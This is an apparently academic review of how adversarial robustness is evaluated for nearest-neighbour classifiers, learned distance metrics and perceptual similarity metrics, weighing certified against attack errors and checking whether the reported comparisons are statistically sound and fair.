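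| Radius | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin penalty with adversarial training | Margin penalty for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 4/255 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at the smallest radius and the highest at the largest. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one radius. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of radii, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has the lower robust error throughout the first set and the other has the lower error throughout the second. Adding a few more radii to a table therefore never rules out a reversal in the ranking at the radii between them.

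A curve can also show that a method has adapted to the radius used in training. The error curves of two networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, change slope near 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past that distance from the data. ARML has no target radius, so it shouldn't have this problem. LMNN-CR, which penalises margins below a target τ, could be more prone to it.

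Risse and colleagues plot attack errors, so a crossing may partly reflect an attack that works better on one classifier than on another. For K-NN, an evaluator can plot attack and certified error as the ends of an interval for each metric and see at which radii the two metrics' intervals don't overlap.

### How much 1,000 test inputs can show

An error rate p measured on n randomly chosen inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.016 for an error rate of 0.5 and 0.005 for an error rate of 0.03. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

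For the exact 1-NN errors on MNIST at radius 1.0, these intervals are 0.246 to 0.302 for the Euclidean distance and 0.196 to 0.248 for ARML. They overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the difference is due to chance. If the two error rates came from separate samples, the difference of 0.052 would have a standard error of 0.019 and a confidence interval of 0.014 to 0.090, which excludes zero.

Testing both metrics on the same inputs usually allows a sharper comparison, because an input that defeats both metrics says nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the inputs on which they disagree. Let b be the number that only the Euclidean distance gets wrong and c the number that only ARML gets wrong. If the two metrics were equally good, b and c would differ only by chance, and

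z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

would exceed 2 in size only about one time in twenty.

Computing z requires results for each input, but the error totals give a lower bound. On MNIST, b − c is 274 − 222 = 52. The number of disagreements, b + c, is largest if the metrics have no errors in common. It is then 496, and z is 2.3. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Any shared errors would raise z and strengthen the evidence, so ARML's 1-NN advantage at this radius probably holds for other MNIST images too.

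On USPS at radius 1.0, the 1-NN errors are 0.565 and 0.585, a difference of 20 inputs. The published totals don't show how many inputs the metrics disagree on. If they disagree on 60, split 40 to 20 in ARML's favour, z is 2.6 and the difference is probably real. If they disagree on 300, split 160 to 140, z is 1.2 and chance could easily explain the difference.

Some differences are too small to pass the test at all. If two metrics disagree on five inputs and all five favour ARML, a split that uneven in either direction still has a probability of 1/16 under an exact version of the test. Of ARML's 30 leads and ties in the 1-NN table, six involve five inputs or fewer, including the two ties on USPS.

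Pairing also removes much of the effect of an unusually hard sample. On the 1,000 sampled Pendigits inputs, the 1-NN clean error is 0.032 for the Euclidean distance and 0.028 for ARML. On the full test set of 3,498, the Euclidean distance's error is only 0.023. Comparing ARML's error on the sample with the Euclidean distance's error on the full test set would make the Euclidean distance look better, although ARML made fewer errors on the same inputs.

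The interval test has the same limitation, since its result holds only for the inputs tested. On MNIST at radius 1.0, ARML's certified error is below LMNN's attack error by 60 inputs, which is a significant difference under McNemar's test even if the two sets of errors don't overlap at all. On Splice at radius 0.4, ARML passes the interval test against the Euclidean distance by only 10 inputs (0.666 to 0.676), and another sample might not separate the two.

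None of these calculations covers variation in training. ARML chooses neighbours at random while it learns, and Wang and colleagues report only one set of errors for each metric. In their LMNN-CR study, Yang and colleagues repeat the comparison on 20 random training and test splits of each small dataset. On Sonar, one of the ten, mean accuracy is 86.67% for LMNN and 87.78% for LMNN-CR, with standard deviations of 4.10 and 3.53. These standard deviations reflect differences in difficulty between splits as well as differences between the methods. Reporting the difference in accuracy on each split would have shown how consistently LMNN-CR was ahead.

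### Whether the comparison was fair

ARML's training loss and the certified errors at K = 11 both use the plane formula, so training may improve the bound more than it improves true robustness. On MNIST at radius 1.0, ARML's certified error is 0.084 lower than that of the Euclidean distance, but its attack error is only 0.027 lower. This could be because the bound is tighter for ARML, or because the attack is too weak to show ARML's full advantage. For K = 1, where the errors are exact, ARML's error is still 0.052 lower, so that advantage can't be an artefact of the bound.

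The unequal tuning may also have favoured ARML. The paper doesn't explain how ARML's settings were chosen, although on Splice and Satimage the results change little with the neighbourhood size. The baselines might have been more robust with settings other than the library's defaults, and ITML's results make this worth checking. ITML's objective favours matrices close to a starting one, yet at radius 0.5 on MNIST its 1-NN robust error is 0.571, five times that of the Euclidean distance.

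Wang and colleagues chose datasets on which metric learning already does well in clean error. This choice makes it easier to find a metric that improves on both the clean error and the robust error of the Euclidean distance, so the absence of a trade-off may not extend to datasets where the Euclidean distance is hard to beat. The choice doesn't obviously favour ARML over LMNN or NCA. Training and evaluation both use the ℓ2 norm, so the experiment doesn't test robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

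Four reviewers assessed the paper by Wang and colleagues for NeurIPS 2020. One thought the experiments were its main problem, because the baselines were old and four of the datasets "very simple and easy to classify". Two listed earlier work on adversarial examples and metric learning that the paper had left out, and one of them objected that the experiments included no such method. The fourth thought that no robust metric-learning methods existed and asked for a comparison with robust neural networks instead. This reviewer also asked how Wang and colleagues had chosen the radii. According to the published paper, the radii serve only to display the results and play no part in training.

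Wang and colleagues argue that ARML was the first certified defence for a K-NN classifier with a Mahalanobis distance, so no earlier certified method was available for comparison. In the published paper, they add that much of the work the reviewers listed uses adversarial examples in training to improve clean accuracy, or uses a metric-learning loss to make neural networks more robust. These methods do differ in purpose, but a baseline doesn't need its own certificate, because the exact 1-NN method and the K-NN bound work for any matrix M. An evaluator could have scored any method that produces such a matrix, whatever its purpose.

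LMNN-CR would have been an obvious candidate, but it became public only after the submission deadline, though before the final version of the paper. Yang and colleagues also include several baselines that penalise certain matrices or model noise in the data. One penalises M for moving away from the identity matrix, which pulls the learned metric toward the Euclidean distance. On test data with fairly strong Gaussian noise, LMNN-CR matches or beats this baseline on only six of ten datasets. Yang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since they consider the Euclidean distance less sensitive to perturbation than metrics trained to separate the classes. The ARML tables are consistent with this view on five of six datasets. A matrix halfway between NCA's and the identity would therefore be an informative baseline for ARML that takes little computation.

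After the reviews, Wang and colleagues added running times and a comparison with three neural networks. On USPS, 100 training iterations took 66 seconds for LMNN, 146 for ARML and 481 for NCA on the same processor. One of the networks was an ordinary one, which they certified with a method called CROWN. The other two use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. They report that smoothing lowers certified error but raises clean error, while ARML does not raise clean error compared with earlier metric learning.

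This comparison uses an exact error for 1-NN but only an upper bound on the networks' error. A network's certified error may be higher simply because its certificate is looser, so the interval test requires the network's attack error. The group's 2019 comparison on MNIST included the attack error of an undefended network, and the Euclidean 1-NN classifier passes the test against that network. The 2020 comparison gives only certified errors.

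After the additions to the paper by Wang and colleagues, the reviewer who had objected to the missing robust methods was satisfied, and the one who had asked for neural networks welcomed the new baselines. A third appreciated them but left the review unchanged, because the fairness of comparing the metric with deep networks was debatable. The reviewer who had criticised the datasets added no comment. The meta-review recommended acceptance on the grounds that the contributions outweighed the flaws in execution, but still encouraged Wang and colleagues to add robust metric-learning baselines, which the published tables do not include.

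### Averages over radii and other single scores

For each metric and dataset, the experiment produces 18 numbers: six exact errors for K = 1 and 12 bounds for K = 11. A single score is easier to rank. One candidate is the average certified radius, the mean of c(x) over the test inputs. It equals the area above the certified-error curve:

average of c(x) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − certified error at r) dr.

Every radius counts equally in this area, including radii larger than any change the application needs to withstand. Two inputs with certified radii of 0.1 and 3.9 have the same average radius as two inputs with radii of 2.0 each, but at radius 1.0 the first pair has a certified error of 0.5 and the second has zero.

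The ranking by average radius can also depend on where the radii are capped. For Splice with K = 11, interpolating linearly between the published certified errors and counting every radius above 0.5 as 0.5 gives an approximate average of 0.279 for ARML and 0.238 for NCA. With the cap at 0.1, NCA is slightly ahead, 0.084 to 0.083. The average radius also resembles what ARML maximises in training, the average distance to the planes of nearby pairs, so it would be a poor choice for a neutral comparison.

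In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) criticise the average certified radius as a score for randomized smoothing, the field that uses it most. In randomized smoothing, the certified radius of an input is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is zero if p is at most one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Evaluators have to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, which caps the radius they can certify.

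They consider a dataset with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same label, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. Another gives the right label to 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its smoothed version makes no clean errors. The average certified radii depend on how many copies the evaluator draws:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant label | Right on 90% of copies |
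|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher score. At the usual budget of 100,000, it reaches about 1.9, while the other classifier can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. More generally, Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can exceed any given average if the evaluator draws enough copies.

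Easy inputs also contribute far more to the average certified radius than hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an input's radius, as much as raising p from zero to 0.76. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, plain training with noise had an average certified radius of 0.56, and the best specialised method had 0.76. But plain training had higher clean accuracy, because the specialised methods did worse on hard inputs. To exploit the score, Sun and colleagues discarded hard inputs during training, sampled easy ones more often and pushed their p as close to 1 as possible. They obtained the highest average yet reported on CIFAR-10.

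Of 13 papers on randomized smoothing from major conferences, ten customised their models and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten relied on the average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p over the inputs instead of the average radius. For a fixed σ and number of copies, this distribution contains the same information as the whole certified-error curve.

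K-NN certificates don't depend on a number of noisy copies, so that part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. Easy inputs still dominate the score, though, because a plain average of distances gives more weight to inputs far from the boundary. Yang and colleagues use a similar score, the average adversarial margin. On their MNIST subset, adding their robustness penalty to a low-rank metric called CAP raises the average margin from 0.222 to 0.226, but accuracy under fairly strong spherical noise falls from 91.4% to 90.9%. The larger margin brought no visible gain in accuracy under this noise, although the drop is only ten of 2,000 test images and may be chance.

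The median certified radius, at which certified error reaches one half, is less sensitive to easy inputs. Interpolating between the published values for K = 11 on MNIST gives a median of roughly 1.43 for ARML and 1.27 for the Euclidean distance. But the median ignores how vulnerable the weaker half of the inputs is, and those inputs may matter most in a security application. If the application limits the attacker to a known radius, the errors at that radius are more useful than any of these averages, provided that the evaluator fixes the radius before seeing the results.

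## Metrics computed by neural networks: certificates against attack results

Image-search systems and perceptual similarity metrics usually measure distances between embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes from images. The boundary between two embeddings is still flat, so the plane formula gives the distance to it in embedding space. But the attacker's budget applies to the pixels, and the network may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the embedding. To get a certificate, an evaluator therefore has to bound how far a pixel change of a given size can move the embedding. An attack needs no such bound and can be run on almost any network.

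### From the embedding back to the pixels

Call the network φ, and suppose that a 1-NN classifier compares embeddings by Euclidean distance. The query's embedding is at distance p from the nearest right-label embedding and at a larger distance q from the nearest wrong-label one. As in the Lipschitz bound for a Mahalanobis distance, the label can't change while the query's embedding moves by less than half the difference,

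ε = (q − p)/2.

The size of ε alone gives no information about the input. Two toy networks that each map one number to another illustrate this. The first leaves its input unchanged, and the second computes tanh(1000x), which rises from nearly −1 to nearly 1 in a narrow strip around zero. The gallery has a right-label point at 1 and a wrong-label point at −1. The first network maps these to 1 and −1 exactly, and the second does so almost exactly.

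| | φ(x) = x | φ(x) = tanh(1000x) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.762 | 0.001 |
| Embedding of the query | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| p and q | 0.238 and 1.762 | 0.238 and 1.762 |
| ε | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Lipschitz constant L | 1 | 1,000 |
| Certified radius ε/L | 0.762 | 0.00076 |
| Smallest successful change | 0.762 | 0.001 |

The embeddings alone don't distinguish these two cases, although one query is 762 times easier to attack. The difference comes from the network's Lipschitz constant L. A change δ in the input moves the embedding by at most L‖δ‖, so any classifier whose label is safe up to ε in the embedding space is also safe in the input space as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than ε/L. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove this in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* and call their theorem "somewhat trivial". The Mahalanobis bound is the special case in which L is the square root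 of the largest eigenvalue of M.

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with two layers. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers is an easy way to get a valid upper bound, but the bound is usually far too high. For example, if ten layers each enlarge some distance by a factor of 2, the bound is 1,024, even if no single change in the input is enlarged by the full factor in all ten.

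### Three routes to a certificate

Researchers have avoided this problem in several ways. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, build a network whose constant is 1 by design. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, take an ordinary network and average its embeddings over noisy copies of the image. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, compare inputs with a few learned examples, in a space where they can calculate distances to the boundary directly. The certificates differ in what they cover:

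| | LipSim | RetrievalGuard | Nearest prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified decision | Which of two images is closer to a reference | Class of the nearest gallery image | Class of the nearest prototype |
| Classifier covered | The trained network | An average of the network over noisy copies | The trained classifier |
| Confidence | Certain | 99% for each image | Certain |
| Radius measured in | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | Several distances, including a perceptual one |
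| Largest possible radius | 1 | About 1.35 times the noise level | No fixed limit |

### LipSim: a constant of 1 by design

LipSim is a perceptual metric, so evaluators judge it by its agreement with people about which of two candidate images is more similar to a reference image. In K-NN terms, the reference is the query and the candidates are a gallery of two. LipSim's feature extractor consists of layers that can't increase the distance between any two inputs. The next step shortens any embedding longer than 1 to length 1, which can't increase distances either. The metric then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them.

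Ghazanfari and colleagues describe LipSim as both the first perceptual metric with provable guarantees and the first certifiably robust distance metric. The second description is too broad, since ARML already had certificates in 2020.

The design limits the size of certificates. Embeddings that are equally similar to both candidates form a plane through the origin, because cosine similarity ignores length. Every embedding is within 1 of the origin, and therefore within 1 of this plane. With L = 1, the certified radius is at most the distance to the plane, so no image can have a certificate for changes longer than 1. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

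LipSim was trained to imitate DreamSim, an ensemble of three networks that was the most accurate perceptual metric at the time. On the test set of NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgements, DreamSim matches the human answer 96.2% of the time and the first version of LipSim 86.6%. An attack at ℓ2 radius 3 lowers these accuracies to 0.9% for DreamSim and 26.5% for LipSim. Further training on NIGHTS raises LipSim's accuracy under this attack to as much as 53.1%. But LipSim's certificates do not extend to radius 3, so every version has a certified error of 100% there.

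### RetrievalGuard: averaging over noisy copies

Wu and colleagues start from a network h with no guarantee and define a smoothed embedding g(x), the average of h(x + z) over Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ. Averaging limits how quickly the embedding can move, because two nearby images have almost the same set of noisy copies. If no embedding is longer than 1, the smoothed network has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. A slightly tighter version of the argument gives the certified radius

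r = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + (q − p)/8),

where p and q are now distances between smoothed embeddings and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from random copies and subtracts an allowance for sampling error from q − p. With the settings in the experiments (128-dimensional embeddings, 100,000 copies and 99% confidence), the allowance is 0.068. If the estimated distances are p = 0.6 and q = 1.1, the allowance reduces the difference from 0.5 to 0.432, and with σ = 1 the certified radius is 0.27. With 10,000 copies, the allowance rises to 0.215 and the radius falls to 0.18.

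The 99% applies to each image separately, so among 1,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be expected to be wrong. The guarantee covers only g, and the original network h remains as easy to attack as before. Embedding one image with 100,000 copies took about three minutes on a graphics processor. The gallery images must be embedded the same way, which would take more than ten days on one processor for 5,000 images.

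No two embeddings of length 1 or less are more than 2 apart, so q − p can't exceed 2. The formula therefore gives at most 1.35σ. A larger σ allows larger certificates but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. In tests on product photographs, low noise gave a high share of certified results at small radii and none at large ones. High noise allowed certified results at larger radii but lowered the share at small radii, including radius zero. Training h on noisy images improved the results at every noise level.

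Wu and colleagues plot these results as certified recall at 1, which counts a correct result only if it has a certificate for the stated radius. Their main experiments don't include an attack, so the gap between certified and attack error is unknown. At radius zero, part of the certified error comes from sampling alone. With 100,000 copies, about 4% of images have the right nearest neighbour but too small a margin to be certified after the allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 copies, the figure is 14%.

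Smoothed metrics average the embeddings of noisy copies of an image because it is unclear how the copies could vote on a vector. But the class of the nearest gallery image is a discrete label, so the copies could vote on that, as they do in ordinary randomized smoothing. With 100,000 copies, such a vote can certify a radius of up to about 3.8σ, and the gallery needs no smoothing. Whether voting would give larger radii than averaging on real images depends on how consistently the copies vote.

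### Certificates for nearest prototypes

A nearest-prototype classifier replaces the gallery with a small set of learned examples, often one or a few per class, and gives each input the label of the closest. It is a 1-NN classifier over these prototypes, so the geometry of planes and quadratic programmes applies to it directly. Voráček and Hein give algorithms that compute the minimal perturbation exactly, and faster ones that compute lower bounds on it, for several measures of perturbation size.

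An older certificate for these classifiers is half the difference between the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class and the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class. This is the ε from the embedding argument with L = 1. It takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier already computes both distances, but it is looser than the distance to the plane.

Khan and colleagues report that Voráček and Hein's classifier has a clean accuracy of 97.3% on MNIST. At ℓ2 radius 1.58, its certified accuracy is about six percentage points higher than that of an earlier prototype method that uses the half-difference. The improvement may come from better prototypes as well as a tighter bound.

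Khan and colleagues also quote a certified accuracy of 96.2% "at ε₁ = 1", compared with 95.0% for 1-NN. The radius must refer to a different norm, probably ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), because Wang and colleagues' exact result for 1-NN on MNIST at ℓ2 radius 1.0 is an accuracy of only 72.6%. A reader who missed the subscript would think prototypes had nearly solved the problem at ℓ2 radius 1.0.

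For colour images, raw pixel distances separate the classes poorly, so Voráček and Hein also use LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features. They measure the attacker's change in LPIPS as well, so a change of size r moves the features by r and the calculation doesn't need the network's Lipschitz constant.

Khan and colleagues report that their prototype classifier has 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network has 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack. If both were tested on the same images at the same LPIPS radius, the prototype classifier passes the interval test, because its certified error of 59.5% is well below the network's attack error of 90.2%.

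The certificate covers only changes that are small in LPIPS distance. LPIPS is itself easy to attack, because some pixel changes too small for people to notice alter its features greatly. These changes are large in LPIPS distance, so the certificate does not cover them. A system that must withstand small pixel changes would still need a bound on the LPIPS network's Lipschitz constant.

### Plotting different certificates together

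Wang and colleagues' plot comparing ARML with neural networks contains three kinds of curve. The curve for 1-NN with ARML shows the exact error. The curve for the ordinary network shows an upper bound on the error from CROWN, which tracks how far a change can spread through the layers. The curves for the two smoothed networks show upper bounds that hold only with a stated probability.

Part of the gap between two curves may therefore come from loose bounds. Suppose that at some radius 1-NN has an exact robust error of 0.22 and a network has a certified error of 0.60. If an attack on the network succeeds on 0.10 of the inputs, the network's robust error is between 0.10 and 0.60, so it could be above or below 0.22. If the attack succeeds on 0.30, the network's robust error is at least 0.30, so 1-NN is more robust on those inputs, whatever the network's certified error.

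With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, a smoothed network can certify a radius of at most about 0.95. Its certified error at radius 1.0 is therefore 100%, however robust it is. The number of copies causes the sharp rise in the curve just before that radius, and adding more copies would move the rise to the right only slowly.

The three kinds of curve also differ in what their value at radius zero measures. For exact 1-NN it is the clean error, but for a smoothed network it also counts inputs on which the vote was right but too close to certify. A plot could show these differences by adding a second curve for each network's attack error and stating the method and confidence level of each certificate.

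### A Lipschitz condition checked on random neighbours

Building a network from restricted layers usually lowers its accuracy, and smoothing is slow. Khan and colleagues try a cheaper method, in which training penalises an ordinary network for enlarging distances. For each training image x, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to make a neighbour y and applies the penalty

[‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²]₊.

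The penalty is zero if the distance between the embeddings of x and y is at most L times the distance between x and y, with the target L set at 0.032. After training, the network is frozen and a prototype classifier is fitted on its embeddings. Dividing a test image's ε by 0.032 would not give a certified radius.

The first obstacle is that the networks often violate the condition even on the sampled pairs. At the end of training, they violated it on 25% of pairs for MNIST, 55% for Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes) and 95% for CIFAR-10. Making the penalty ten times heavier reduced the violations to 4%, 13% and 40%, but also lowered clean accuracy on Imagenette from 66% to 31%.

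Meeting the target on every sampled pair still wouldn't give a certificate, because random noise rarely points in the direction the network enlarges most. A linear map that keeps one direction of a 784-pixel image at full length and erases all the others has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For a random neighbour, only about 1/28 of the change typically lies along that direction, and the average enlargement is 0.028. Khan and colleagues measured the same average for their MNIST network. Their network isn't this map, but the measurement doesn't rule out a constant of 1. If the constant were 1, dividing by 0.032 would make each radius about 31 times too large.

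The average even suggests that the true constant is well above the target. The MNIST network produces embeddings with 16 dimensions. A linear map from 784 dimensions to 16 can have an average enlargement of 0.028 only if its constant is at least 0.196, six times the target. The network isn't linear, so this doesn't prove that its constant is that large, but it shows that a small average on random pairs is weak evidence of a small constant.

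Khan and colleagues acknowledge that ε/L is not a certified radius for their networks and describe their robustness results as empirical. On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty has a clean accuracy of 98.1% and an accuracy of 52.9% under a many-step gradient attack that may change every pixel by 0.20. Under the same attack, the accuracy of every version without the penalty drops to nearly zero. The penalty also raises the average ℓ2 change needed to flip a label, measured with a different attack, from 1.57 to 2.93.

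On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowers the prototype classifier's clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5%, and the average change needed to flip a label stays at 0.194. The method's benefit beyond MNIST is therefore uncertain, even as an empirical defence. Each attack also used only one random restart.

An evaluator could still treat ε/L as a hypothetical radius and test it with attacks. If an attack flips an image's label with a change smaller than that radius, the assumed L is wrong, but failed attacks can't prove L correct, however many there are.

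### A certified metric against one that resists attacks better

The NIGHTS results in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) raise the question of whether an evaluator should prefer a metric with a certificate to one that withstands attacks much better. The paper fine-tunes the image encoder of CLIP, a network that embeds images and text, to resist attacks.

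During this training, an attack searches for the change to an image, of at most 4/255 in any colour value, that moves its embedding farthest from the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered image. Training the encoder to reduce that distance produces R-CLIP-F. This resembles the penalty that Khan and colleagues use, except that an attack finds the neighbour. The attack may still miss the worst neighbour, so this method doesn't yield a certificate either.

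R-CLIP-F can answer similarity questions without training on human judgements, which Croce and colleagues call the zero-shot setting, or after fine-tuning on NIGHTS. The attacker has full access to the network and changes the reference image by up to 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The two LipSim versions with a number in their names were trained further on NIGHTS, with different margins. All figures are accuracies in percent.

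| Metric | NIGHTS: clean | NIGHTS: attacked | BAPPS: clean | BAPPS: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 95.4 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| LipSim, first version | 86.6 | 26.5 | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| LipSim-Margin0.2 | 88.5 | 46.6 | 74.0 | 15.1 |
| LipSim-Margin0.5 | 85.1 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 12.3 |
| R-CLIP-F, zero-shot | 90.6 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 6.0 |
| R-CLIP-F, fine-tuned | 95.3 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 20.1 |

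On NIGHTS, fine-tuned R-CLIP-F has a clean error of 4.7% and an attack error of 18.4%. For LipSim-Margin0.5, the errors are 14.9% and 46.9%. LipSim's certificates end at radius 1, so they don't bound its error at the attack's budget of 3. At radius 3, the robust error is therefore between 18.4% and 100% for R-CLIP-F and between 46.9% and 100% for LipSim.

LipSim's failures are certain, but stronger attacks could still overturn R-CLIP-F's successes. R-CLIP-F's robust error would reach 46.9% if better attacks broke another 28.5% of all the test questions, about a third of those that have survived so far. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence lost far more than that once Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack. Croce and colleagues found that longer and gradient-free attacks changed almost nothing, but they ran them on the zero-shot version.

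LipSim's certificates can apply at radii up to 1, but the interval test would still be hard for it to pass. Its certified error can't be lower than its clean error of 14.9%, while R-CLIP-F's attack error at these radii should be no higher than the 18.4% at radius 3 and is probably much lower. LipSim-Margin0.5 could therefore pass only if almost every correct answer had a certificate and the attack raised R-CLIP-F's error nearly as much at radius 1 as at radius 3. R-CLIP-F can't pass against LipSim at any radius because it has no certificates, so its certified error is always 100%.

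Smoothing could give R-CLIP-F certificates at small radii, but no useful ones at radius 3. Averaging its embeddings would require noise with a standard deviation σ of more than 2.2, over twice the range of a pixel value. Even a vote over 100,000 noisy copies would need a σ of about 0.8, and nearly all the copies would have to agree.

### What the comparison leaves open

LipSim and R-CLIP-F differ in much more than certification, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of certification alone. LipSim uses a convolutional network with restricted layers, trained to imitate DreamSim on ImageNet. R-CLIP-F uses ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network without such restrictions, which was pretrained on about two billion captioned images before adversarial training.

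Pre-training alone doesn't explain R-CLIP-F's robustness, because ordinary CLIP had the same pre-training and architecture, and its accuracy under attack is zero with or without fine-tuning on NIGHTS. But pre-training may explain much of the difference in clean accuracy and may have given the adversarial training better features to start from. A fairer test would apply both methods to networks with the same pre-training, as far as restricted layers allow.

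The models also differ in training norm: LipSim's design limits ℓ2 changes, while R-CLIP-F was trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. Neither budget contains the other, because changing every colour value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, about twice the ℓ2 budget of 3, while a change of ℓ2 length 3 can alter a few pixels completely. The ℓ2 attack is closer to LipSim's purpose, so the choice of norm can't explain R-CLIP-F's advantage on NIGHTS. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, which does favour R-CLIP-F, its fine-tuned version has an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 32.8% for LipSim-Margin0.5.

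R-CLIP-F does score lower than LipSim on some tests. In BAPPS, an older dataset, each question is which of two distorted versions of a small image patch looks closer to the original. Under ℓ2 attack, zero-shot R-CLIP-F keeps 6.0% accuracy on BAPPS, while the three versions of LipSim keep between 7.4% and 15.1%. The attack ran on 6,000 questions, so the nine-point gap between R-CLIP-F and the best LipSim version isn't chance. These figures come from Croce and colleagues' own table, and they contradict the paper's claim that its robust encoders have higher accuracy under attack than the earlier metrics on BAPPS too. Under ℓ∞ attack, zero-shot R-CLIP-F does better than LipSim, with 19.0% against at most 7.0%. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS raises R-CLIP-F's ℓ2 result on BAPPS to 20.1%, above all three versions of LipSim.

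The choice of encoder also matters. With the same adversarial training but a different encoder of similar size, ViT-B/32, zero-shot R-CLIP-F scores 16.5% on BAPPS under the ℓ2 attack, slightly more than the best LipSim. With a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, it scores 52.2% on NIGHTS, slightly less than LipSim-Margin0.5. Whether adversarially trained encoders beat certified ones therefore depends on the encoder, the norm and the dataset.

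At radii below 1, LipSim guarantees for each image with a certificate that no ℓ2 attack within the certified radius will change the answer, including attacks not yet invented. R-CLIP-F has no such guarantee, but it agrees better with people on NIGHTS and is much more resistant to the best attacks tried so far at radius 3. For changes of that size, LipSim's certificates give no protection, and LipSim has already failed on nearly half of the test questions.

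R-CLIP-F's gain in clean accuracy also depends on the task and the baseline. Without fine-tuning on human judgements, adversarial training improves CLIP from 87.2% to 90.6% on NIGHTS and from 68.2% to 74.0% on BAPPS. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the encoder rely more on features meaningful to people. But when the baseline is CLIP fine-tuned on NIGHTS, the gain on that dataset disappears (95.4% compared with 95.3%).

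The same encoder gets worse as a classifier. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 71.8% to 62.6%, and its average over 13 other classification datasets falls from 71.6% to 60.2%. R-CLIP-F therefore still has the usual loss of accuracy, which an evaluation limited to similarity judgements would not show.

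## What the three errors say about robustness in use

An evaluator measures all three errors on a fixed set of inputs, with a fixed gallery and a limit on how much each input can be changed. In use, the inputs are new, the gallery grows, and nobody enforces the limit. Predicting the metric's performance in use from any of these errors therefore requires an extra assumption.

| Error at a stated radius | What it establishes for the test inputs | What use adds to the assumptions |
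|---|---|---|
| Clean error | This share is wrong with no attacker at all | Future inputs resemble the test inputs |
| Attack error | An attacker can make at least this share wrong | Real attackers know no more and search no better than the one in the test |
| Certified error | No attacker can make more than this share wrong | Attackers stay within the norm and radius, and the gallery, K and M stay the same |

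A metric with lower clean error can still perform worse in use. Fine-tuning R-CLIP-F on NIGHTS made it agree with people more often on that dataset. Croce and colleagues also use the encoder, with and without this fine-tuning, to screen images for explicit content, giving each image the class of its nearest neighbour in a gallery of 1,500. The fine-tuning lowers accuracy from 88.6% to 78.4% on safe images and from 92.2% to 85.0% on unsafe ones, so someone who chose between the two versions by clean error on NIGHTS would get the worse screening tool. Attack error and certified error also depend on the assumption that a metric that does better on the test set will do better in use, because evaluators compute them from the same kind of test set.

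### Harmless changes outside the radius

Suppose an MNIST image shows a 1 as a white vertical stroke 20 pixels high. Moving the stroke one pixel sideways turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, a change of ℓ2 length √40, or about 6.3. A person would still read it as a 1, but the change is more than four times as long as the average change needed to fool a Euclidean 1-NN classifier on MNIST (1.491). A certificate for radius 1.0 doesn't cover a change this large. The classifier may well get the shifted image right, since the shift isn't aimed at the nearest boundary, but we can only find out by testing it on shifted images.

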